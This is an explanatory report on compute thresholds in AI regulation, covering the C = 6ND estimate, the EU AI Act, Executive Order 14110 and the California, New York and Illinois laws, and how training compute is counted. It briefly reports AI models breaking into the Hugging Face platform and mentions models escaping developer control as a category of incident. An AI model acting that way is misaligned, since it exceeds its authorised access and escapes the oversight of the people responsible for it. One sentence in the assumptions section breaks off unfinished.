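# Compute-Based Controls on AI Training and Who Can Train Large Models

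## What compute-based controls are and what they assume

Compute-based controls are laws and proposals that use computing power to decide which AI models, companies or machines a rule applies to. "Compute" is short for computing power and can mean either the hardware or the amount of calculation it performs. According to the Institute for Law & AI's article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first compute threshold in force came with US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office in 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, also contains a threshold. The reasoning is that nobody can say in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, but its developer knows roughly how much calculation will go into it, and the machines that do the calculation are large, expensive and hard to obtain.

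### Training, AI chips and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts these parameters. For a language model, the computer takes a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. In post-training, they then tune the model to follow instructions and do better at particular tasks, such as coding. Meta describes both stages for its Llama models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

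Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. AI chips do many multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed for rendering images. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, a peak speed close to 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. A leading model needs far more than one chip, so developers connect thousands of them with fast networking into a cluster, which works on one model as a single machine. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1-405B, its largest model of 2024.

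Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Hardware speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP. The Institute for Law & AI's article compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week.

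### Where C = 6ND comes from

A developer can estimate the training compute of a language model before the run starts, from two numbers. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the compute C is approximately

C = 6ND

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter and per token, as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) does. To make a prediction, the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. This step, called the forward pass, takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass then works out how to change the parameters. It takes about twice as many operations, 4N per token, because at every layer the chip calculates both how the error depends on that layer's parameters and how it depends on the values that came in from the layer before. The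 second result lets the calculation continue backwards. Together the two passes take 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run of D tokens.

INTELLECT-1 is a small example. The company Prime Intellect and its partners trained this model in late 2024 on chips that 30 separate contributors supplied. It has 10 billion parameters, and Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, give the training data as 1 trillion tokens:

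6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure Meta reports. The Llama run used about 630 times as much compute as the INTELLECT-1 run and exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The formula is rough and leaves out, among other things, a part of the calculation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. This makes little difference for Llama. Erben and colleagues compared the formula's result with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ and found a gap of about 6 per cent. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so for these models N must count only the active parameters. With that adjustment the formula is still the standard approximation, and *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training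 data, applies it to more than a dozen open models.

### Four kinds of control

A threshold on models imposes legal duties based on the total compute used in a training run, measured in operations. The EU AI Act works this way, and so did part of Executive Order 14110. The duties are the same whether the developer reaches that total in a month on many chips or in a year on fewer.

A threshold on clusters applies to whoever owns the hardware and is based on computing speed. Executive Order 14110 also included one, which required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. Heim and Koessler point out that such a rule concerns possession alone, since the same machines can train models or run finished ones. The cluster and model thresholds also need not cover the same activity. If chips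 run at 40 per cent of their peak speed, close to what Meta achieved, a cluster at the reporting threshold would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the order's duties for models began. A cluster a third of that size would take about three months, and its owner would not have to report it.

Limits on access to chips work earlier, by preventing certain groups from getting the hardware. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and of advanced equipment for making them. It revised the rules a year later. Governments can also use access as an incentive for domestic developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be allowed to accumulate the chips needed for a frontier training run. Unlike a threshold on models,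 an access limit does not require the authorities to know what anyone plans to train, but it also stops harmless uses of the same chips.

Other controls require companies to report their activities and check their customers. The same 2025 paper sorts what governments ask of companies into notice before a frontier training run, information on security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and the results of safety tests. The cloud jobs matter because most AI developers own few chips and rent them from a cloud provider, which outside China is usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A regulator who knows only who owns the chips therefore knows little about who is training on them. Executive Order 14110 called for providers to identify foreign customers who rented enough compute for a very large run, a requirement borrowed from the "know your customer" rules that banks follow.

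In practice, governments combine these tools. A threshold has no effect unless it triggers a duty, usually a duty to report.

### The case for acting on compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI through compute. Its authors come from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. A government that wants to influence what developers build needs some control over at least one of these, and the paper argues that compute is the easiest to control, for four reasons.

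Compute is detectable because large training runs take place in data centres that can cover several football fields and cost up to billions of dollars. Building one requires permits and a power allocation. A single cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Two users also cannot have the same processing time. By contrast, once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

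Compute can be measured because inspectors can count chips, and the chips have published speeds and memory sizes. There are only poor measures of a research team's talent, such as citation counts.

A few companies control the supply chain for AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. It depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs at the time of writing. A government that can influence one of these companies can affect the supply of chips almost everywhere.

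Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, but give data, algorithms and talent no "high" ratings. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, though it is hard to dispute that compute differs from things anyone can copy.

Most product law deals with products on sale or in use, but proponents of compute-based controls want to intervene before a model exists because they consider use much harder to police. Running one copy of a trained model takes only a small number of chips. Once thieves steal the parameters or the developer publishes them, copies may be anywhere. Some harms also do not depend on the scale of use, since a model that designs a dangerous pathogen has to do so only once. However, controls on training leave out most AI compute, which goes to running trained models (inference). *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that the existing instruments were designed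 for training and typically include no assumptions about inference.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute-based controls have drawbacks. Reports on compute use can expose trade secrets and private information, and would be an attractive target for spies. Critics of licensing expect it to shut out competitors and concentrate power in the firms that already have computing clusters. Export controls give the excluded country a reason to build its own chip industry.

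The argument also has a gap, because its four properties belong mainly to hardware, while regulators are worried about capable models. Seeing, counting and withholding chips helps only if dangerous models are in fact trained on large, scarce and visible collections of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes a related criticism, that policy instruments assume such controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

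### The four assumptions

The first assumption is that dangerous capabilities require a lot of training compute. The best evidence for it comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's inputs to its performance. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models over a wide range of sizes and measured the loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. When compute was used efficiently, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. This trend held over many orders of magnitude. But loss is not the same as capability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, during which arithmetic scores stayed near zero in the smaller versions and then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Ability rose with compute, but nobody could have predicted when from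 the loss curve alone. Specialised models can also be risky with little compute, and better training methods keep lowering the amount that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler accept these limits and defend compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. If the assumption fails, a developer can build a dangerous model in a training run too small for any threshold to cover.

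Second, the controls assume that so much compute needs large clusters. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a single H100 would take about 3,000 years to perform the Llama 3.1-405B run. The 112 H100s that INTELLECT-1 used at its peak would take 27 years, and Meta's 16,384 a little over two months. A run of this size therefore needs many chips, but they may not need to be in one place. Traditionally they did, because chips training one model constantly exchange updates and need very fast connections to do so, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that many proposals rely on this. INTELLECT-1 is a small counterexample, since its chips were on three continents and exchanged updates over the internet about every 38 minutes. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, stress that such methods change how developers can use compute but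 do not reduce the amount they need. Export controls could therefore remain effective even where cluster thresholds do not. If the assumption about clusters fails, a developer can spread a very large run over several sites, each below the size that its owner must report.

The third assumption is that few organisations can obtain such clusters, which depends mostly on money and supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* put the number of companies capable of a frontier training run in 2025 at "only a few", each making one or two such runs a year. A regulator can know every member of a group that small, and universities and small firms are spared the burden of regulation. The group may grow, however, because chips get cheaper per operation while a fixed threshold stays the same. If the assumption fails, the regulator will have more developers than it can supervise,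 and denying chips to a few of them will no longer keep the capability rare.

Last, authorities must be able to see the clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* is confident about the largest sites: their power consumption and physical footprint are too big to hide from grid monitoring and satellite images. Sastry and colleagues are a little more careful. An owner might put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. The greater difficulty, to my mind the one that matters most for thresholds on models, is

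## Choosing the threshold and what it triggers

Heim and Koessler divide the task of writing a threshold rule into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which measurable feature those models share, what value of that feature should raise concern, and what a developer above that value must do. The last answer depends on the others. A threshold can justify strict duties if it accurately separates dangerous models from harmless ones, but a FLOP threshold is not very accurate.

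### Compute as a first filter

The links from training compute to loss, from loss to capabilities, and from capabilities to harm are all loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They conclude that a threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do should then determine which safeguards it needs.

Compute comes before testing because the developer knows how much a training run will use before it begins. A model can't be tested until it exists, and even then the results are open to dispute. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a score, failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it, and a developer can choose the tests that suit it. Tests are still the better measure, but they cost more, so they come second. Other regulators already work in this order. Under the EU's Digital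 Services Act, an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess the systemic risks it creates, and the user count does not affect the result of that assessment.

A cruder measure should trigger cheaper and more reversible duties, and stricter duties should have a higher threshold. Compute thresholds are well suited to triggering notices, model tests and risk assessments. They should trigger expensive safeguards only as a precaution, which the developer may drop once testing shows that the model is harmless. Heim and Koessler make an exception for thresholds so high that only a handful of rich companies cross them. They also think most AI law should not be based on compute, since discrimination in hiring depends on how an employer uses a model, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

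The argument works best for models above the threshold, where a mistake means the developer does some unnecessary testing. A mistake below the threshold is worse, because a dangerous model gets no further review. Light duties are therefore a reason to set the threshold low. However, a low threshold also covers more developers, including small firms and universities, and gives the regulator more reports than it can check, which is a reason to set it high.

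### The level

In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the training compute of the most capable models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. At that time, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have covered only models larger than any yet known, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. A threshold of 10²⁵ would also have covered the leading existing models, so that a government could check their developers' claims about them. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have left a wide margin of safety but subjected many harmless models to regulation.

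Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it. The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵. By the same month, one model available in the EU had officially passed that level, and outside estimates put several more above it, including OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and a training run of that size costs tens of millions of euros.

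The tenfold gap between the two numbers amounts to about 20 months of growth, because the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. After President Trump revoked the order, American states adopted its threshold of 10²⁶: California in September 2025, New York at the end of that year and Illinois in July 2026. The law firm McDermott traces the Illinois figure directly to the order in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The threshold was meant for future models in 2023, but as compute grew, some existing models had passed it by 2026. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, counts "only a handful" of models above it in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

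When setting a threshold, a regulator may also want to leave room for later improvements to a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would. They suggest a regulator could allow a margin of about a factor of ten for techniques nobody has invented yet. The laws have their own rules on whether compute spent on post-training counts towards the total.

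Executive Order 14110 also set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences. The worry was that a specialised model could help someone design a pathogen even if it was trained with far less compute than a chatbot. Heim and Koessler doubt that this threshold works. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many laboratories can afford to train one. The tools' abilities also depend more on data quality than those of general models do, and there was little research on whether scaling laws hold for them.

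The state laws have no such threshold. They cover only a "foundation model", which they define as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that only designs proteins falls outside that definition, however much compute was used to train it.

### Contesting and extending the line in the EU

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the reasoning in the Act's recitals that developers allocate compute well in advance, so they should know before training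 ends that a model will exceed the threshold.

A provider can contest the presumption but has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because it lets better evidence override the crude measure of compute.

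The Commission can also designate a model that never reached 10²⁵ if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. An annex to the Act lists what to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. None of the American laws has a similar provision, so in the states a model below the line stays outside the law until a legislature amends the law.

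The EU's compute threshold fits awkwardly with the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises whenever someone releases a better model, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ until the Commission changes it. A model just above the threshold in 2026 is far less capable than the most advanced models, so its provider has a good argument that it does not meet the definition. But the Act provides for such arguments to succeed only "exceptionally". If the threshold stays fixed for long enough, more of the models above it will be exceptions than will meet the definition.

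### The revenue test

The three state laws add a second condition based on the developer's revenue. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Including affiliates stops a rich company from avoiding the "large" label by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The legislature explains in the opening findings that the law should address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

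New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Because this test depends on the training run, it covers an expensive model even if the developer has few customers. But computation gets cheaper, and once a run of 10²⁶ operations costs less than $100 million, models that the law would once have covered fall outside it even though they are just as capable.

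The original text also covered some distilled models, meaning models trained on the outputs of a larger one, according to *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman. The amended RAISE Act drops both the cost test and the distillation clause, and uses California's definitions almost word for word. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

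Illinois uses the same two numbers in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. For the revenue threshold, the Act counts everything the developer and its affiliates earn, whether or not it comes from AI, although *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as covering models that generate more than $500 million a year.

### What a developer above the line must do

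Executive Order 14110 came closest to a pure filter. A company had to tell the government about training it was doing or planning, describe how it protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require the protection or the tests, but Heim and Koessler expected the reporting to lead companies to do both, because a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible.

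The EU AI Act requires more: the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Training compute is too crude a measure to justify imposing the same risk-reduction and security duties on every model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler propose that the codes of practice, which spell out the Act's duties, vary the safeguards according to the evaluation results.

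In California every frontier developer has a few inexpensive duties. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The Act defines that as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those in which a model helps someone with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

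A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the capability levels at which the developer considers a model potentially catastrophic and what the developer does when a model reaches them. This is the second filter that Heim and Koessler want, except that the company sets it. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the Act gives the state no power to demand a stricter one. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

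New York and Illinois shorten the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. To operate in either state, a large frontier developer must also file a statement of who owns it and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that only Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent firm. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, but does not judge whether the model is safe.

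John Bailey defends this light approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Both arguments fit a compute threshold well, since a rough rule about whom to ask is good enough when a government mainly wants information.

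The penalties differ far more than the duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU is more likely to lack staff than legal powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A duty to report also doesn't guarantee that regulators hear of an incident first. When two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU learned of it from a company blog post. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, publicly criticised this, according to Gao (2026) in the Chinese business outlet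 Yicai.

| Law | Level (operations) | Second condition | Main duties | Maximum penalties | Status in December 2026 | Who may change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate other models | Notify, evaluate, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, by delegated act |
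| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶; 10²³ for mainly biological sequence data | None | Report training plans, security measures and red-teaming results | None set in the order | Revoked January 2025 | Secretary of Commerce, while in force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500m for heavier duties | All: transparency report, incident reports. Large: safety framework, risk summaries | $1m per violation; large developers only | In force | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
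| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500m for heavier duties | As in California; large developers also file an ownership statement and pay fees | $1m, then $3m; large developers only | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Legislature; the state's AI office can recommend changes |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500m for heavier duties | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | $1m, then $3m in the bill before final passage; large developers only | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | General Assembly; the state emergency agency can recommend changes |

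### Three developers

A search company with $20 billion in revenue whose largest model used 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have no duties under any of the state laws, because the revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold. In the EU, the same model would be eight times over the threshold, so the company would have to meet all of the Act's requirements for systemic risk and could be fined up to $600 million. If the company had stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the presumption of systemic risk would not apply, but the Commission could still designate the model on the grounds that the company has a huge number of users.

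A start-up with $40 million in annual revenue might train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the prices the Commission quoted in 2024, the run would cost hundreds of millions of euros, so the firm would need substantial investment. California's Act would require it to publish the short transparency report, report incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but not to have a safety framework. The Act sets no civil penalty for a firm of this size that fails to report, though an employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The EU makes no allowance for low revenue. Three per cent of the start-up's turnover is $1.2 million, so the higher €15 million maximum applies, which is more than a third of the firm's annual revenue.

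The third developer is a non-profit institute that trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on donated computing time and publishes the model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download. The New York and Illinois laws expressly include non-governmental organisations among the "persons" they cover. Publishing the weights counts as deployment in all three states because the definition includes making a model available for copying or modification. The institute therefore has to publish a transparency report. It is probably not a large developer, although the Acts do not define gross revenues and leave open whether grants count. A New York university doing academic research would be exempt from that state's law, but California has no such exemption.

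Incident reporting would do little in the institute's case. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, and the institute cannot see what people do with copies of the model on their own machines. In the EU, its model falls under the same presumption as the start-up's, and the institute has to assess and reduce the risks. It would have to do so before publication, because neither the institute nor the Commission can recall copies that people have downloaded.

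### The cliff at a single number

With a single threshold, a developer's duties jump at the line even though the models just above and below it are almost identical. The scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured suggests that a developer loses little by staying just below. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations and cuts it to exactly 10²⁶. Loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute, so the cut raises the loss by a factor of 1.05^0.05, or about a quarter of 1 per cent. Users would be unlikely to notice, and the company would avoid the laws in three states, which apply only above 10²⁶.

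Whether developers would keep a model below the threshold depends on the cost of complying. Few companies would weaken a product to avoid publishing a web page with its release date and intended uses. They have more reason to do so if crossing the threshold triggers a yearly audit and a framework that the state can enforce. This supports Heim and Koessler's preference for cheap duties, which give developers less reason to stay below the threshold.

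The EU allows exceptions on both sides of its compute threshold. A provider just above it can argue that its model should be exempt, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model just below it, so stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP is a poor way to avoid them. These exceptions create uncertainty for companies and more work for officials, who have to judge each case individually.

With the revenue test, a developer's obligations increase in two steps instead of all at once. A start-up that crosses 10²⁶ operations faces a small increase. The larger one comes when its revenue passes $500 million, by which time it can afford lawyers and safety staff. Companies are also unlikely to turn away customers to stay below the revenue threshold. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer knows its status when the year begins. Illinois allows a further 90 days before the audit duty starts.

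The revenue test changes nothing for companies that already have high revenue, and these train most of the models near the threshold. They take on all the obligations at once at 10²⁶ operations, as they would under a compute threshold alone. The test also ignores money from investors. A laboratory that has raised several billion dollars but has no product on sale has almost no revenue, so it can train the most powerful model in the world and owe California little more than a transparency report and notice of any accidents. That is hard to defend as a safety rule, since a model is no less dangerous because its developer has yet to sell anything.

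The California legislature found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary. Singer and colleagues list which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. The Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027.

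## Counting the compute behind a model

To know whether its model exceeds a threshold, a developer has to work out how much compute it used in training, but there is no agreed standard for doing this. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, published figures usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and post-training. Both the EU and California count more than that. The most detailed instructions are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

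### From the model and from the hardware

The Commission accepts two methods. One starts from the model and uses the formula C = 6ND. The other starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Erben and colleagues report that it is typically between 20 and 60 per cent in language-model training, because chips must wait for data to move through memory and for earlier steps of the calculation to finish.

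For Llama 3.1-405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hardware count uses Meta's 16,384 H100s, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 80 days, or 6.9 million seconds. The 80 days are an assumption, within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues consider usual for a leading model.

16,384 × (6.9 × 10⁶) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

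The hardware count is 18 per cent higher than the formula's result. Using the detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of the formula closes more than a third of the gap. The rest depends on the assumed running time and utilisation. Assuming a run of 72 days instead of 80 would bring the hardware count close to the detailed count, and each percentage point of utilisation changes the 80-day result by 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a tenth of the EU's threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

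Close agreement between the methods can also be misleading. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens the cluster processes per second by the operations needed per token, then dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula gives the same answer as the first method, apart from any time when the chips were not training. A real cross-check needs an independent record, such as a cloud provider's log of chip-hours.

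One of the Commission's examples looks doubtful for a related reason. For a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the formula, a model that small would need 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other model in the Commission's list. The chips probably ran far below 50 per cent utilisation, or spent many of those hours on something else.

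Peak speed also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that trains in 8-bit but enters the 16-bit speed will report about half its actual total. The Commission counts all floating-point operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues agree in principle but make an exception for BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16, based on the energy the operations use. This coefficient reflects energy use rather than the number of operations, and a developer that used it could shrink its reported total 38-fold. SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations. The EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, and the guidelines have no rule for integer ones.

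A developer may use any method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. If it reports 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true total could therefore be just over 10²⁵. A developer that notifies the Commission must describe its method and give the estimate to two significant figures, although a 30 per cent margin does not support that much precision.

### What goes into the total

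SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Act gives no further detail.

The EU counts compute differently for two tests, so one model can have two correct totals. A model normally counts as "general-purpose", and falls under the AI Act's basic duties, if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave that figure as current in July 2026. For this test, the developer counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. For the 10²⁵ FLOP test of systemic risk, the developer counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes everything that contributed to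 the model's capabilities.

Erben and colleagues, who wrote their study to help the Commission apply the Act, propose a rule somewhere between the two. They would count a computation if it updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They would leave out work whose results another developer could reuse.

| Compute spent on | European Commission, for the 10²⁵ test | SB 53 | Erben and colleagues |
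|---|---|---|---|
| First large training run | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and other post-training | Counts, even after release | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | Not mentioned; the general rule suggests it counts | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data are public | Not mentioned | Does not count if others could reuse the data |
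| Distillation: training the teacher | Does not count | Not mentioned | Does not count |
| Distillation: running the teacher | Not mentioned separately; counts if the outputs are private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts if the outputs are specific to the student |
| Merged models | Training of all the combined parameters counts | Not mentioned | Shared base once, plus each model's own training |
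| Failed experiments and discarded runs | Do not count | Not mentioned | Do not count |

The missing detail matters most for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is a third of the operations needed to learn from it. If the developer trains the model on every attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If the developer trains it on only one attempt in ten, generation accounts for about three quarters. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it only 10¹¹, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute.

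Attempts resemble private synthetic data, so the Commission would probably count them. Research papers do not always do so. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for example, measures training only by the operations spent on updates. That is sensible for comparing training methods, but a developer that used such a figure in a notification would report too little compute. For some methods, the paper's figure also includes updates to a "critic", a helper model that predicts the score. The Commission lets developers leave out the compute for training such helpers, but its guidelines have no explicit rule on running them.

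Synthetic data is material that a model generates for use in training. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100. It exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. On a literal reading, a developer just above the threshold could get below it by publishing its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would exempt all reusable synthetic data, to avoid favouring firms that buy it over firms that make their own. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with a recital of the AI Act, which names synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

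The rule on distillation can produce very low totals. A student model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train may have learned from a teacher that took 10²⁶, and the student's developer can leave out the teacher's training compute even if it also trained the teacher. But the Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it cites distillation as a technique that makes one model hard to separate from another. A company's own distilled model may therefore have the same legal status as its teacher despite the low total, while a competitor's model distilled from the same teacher would not.

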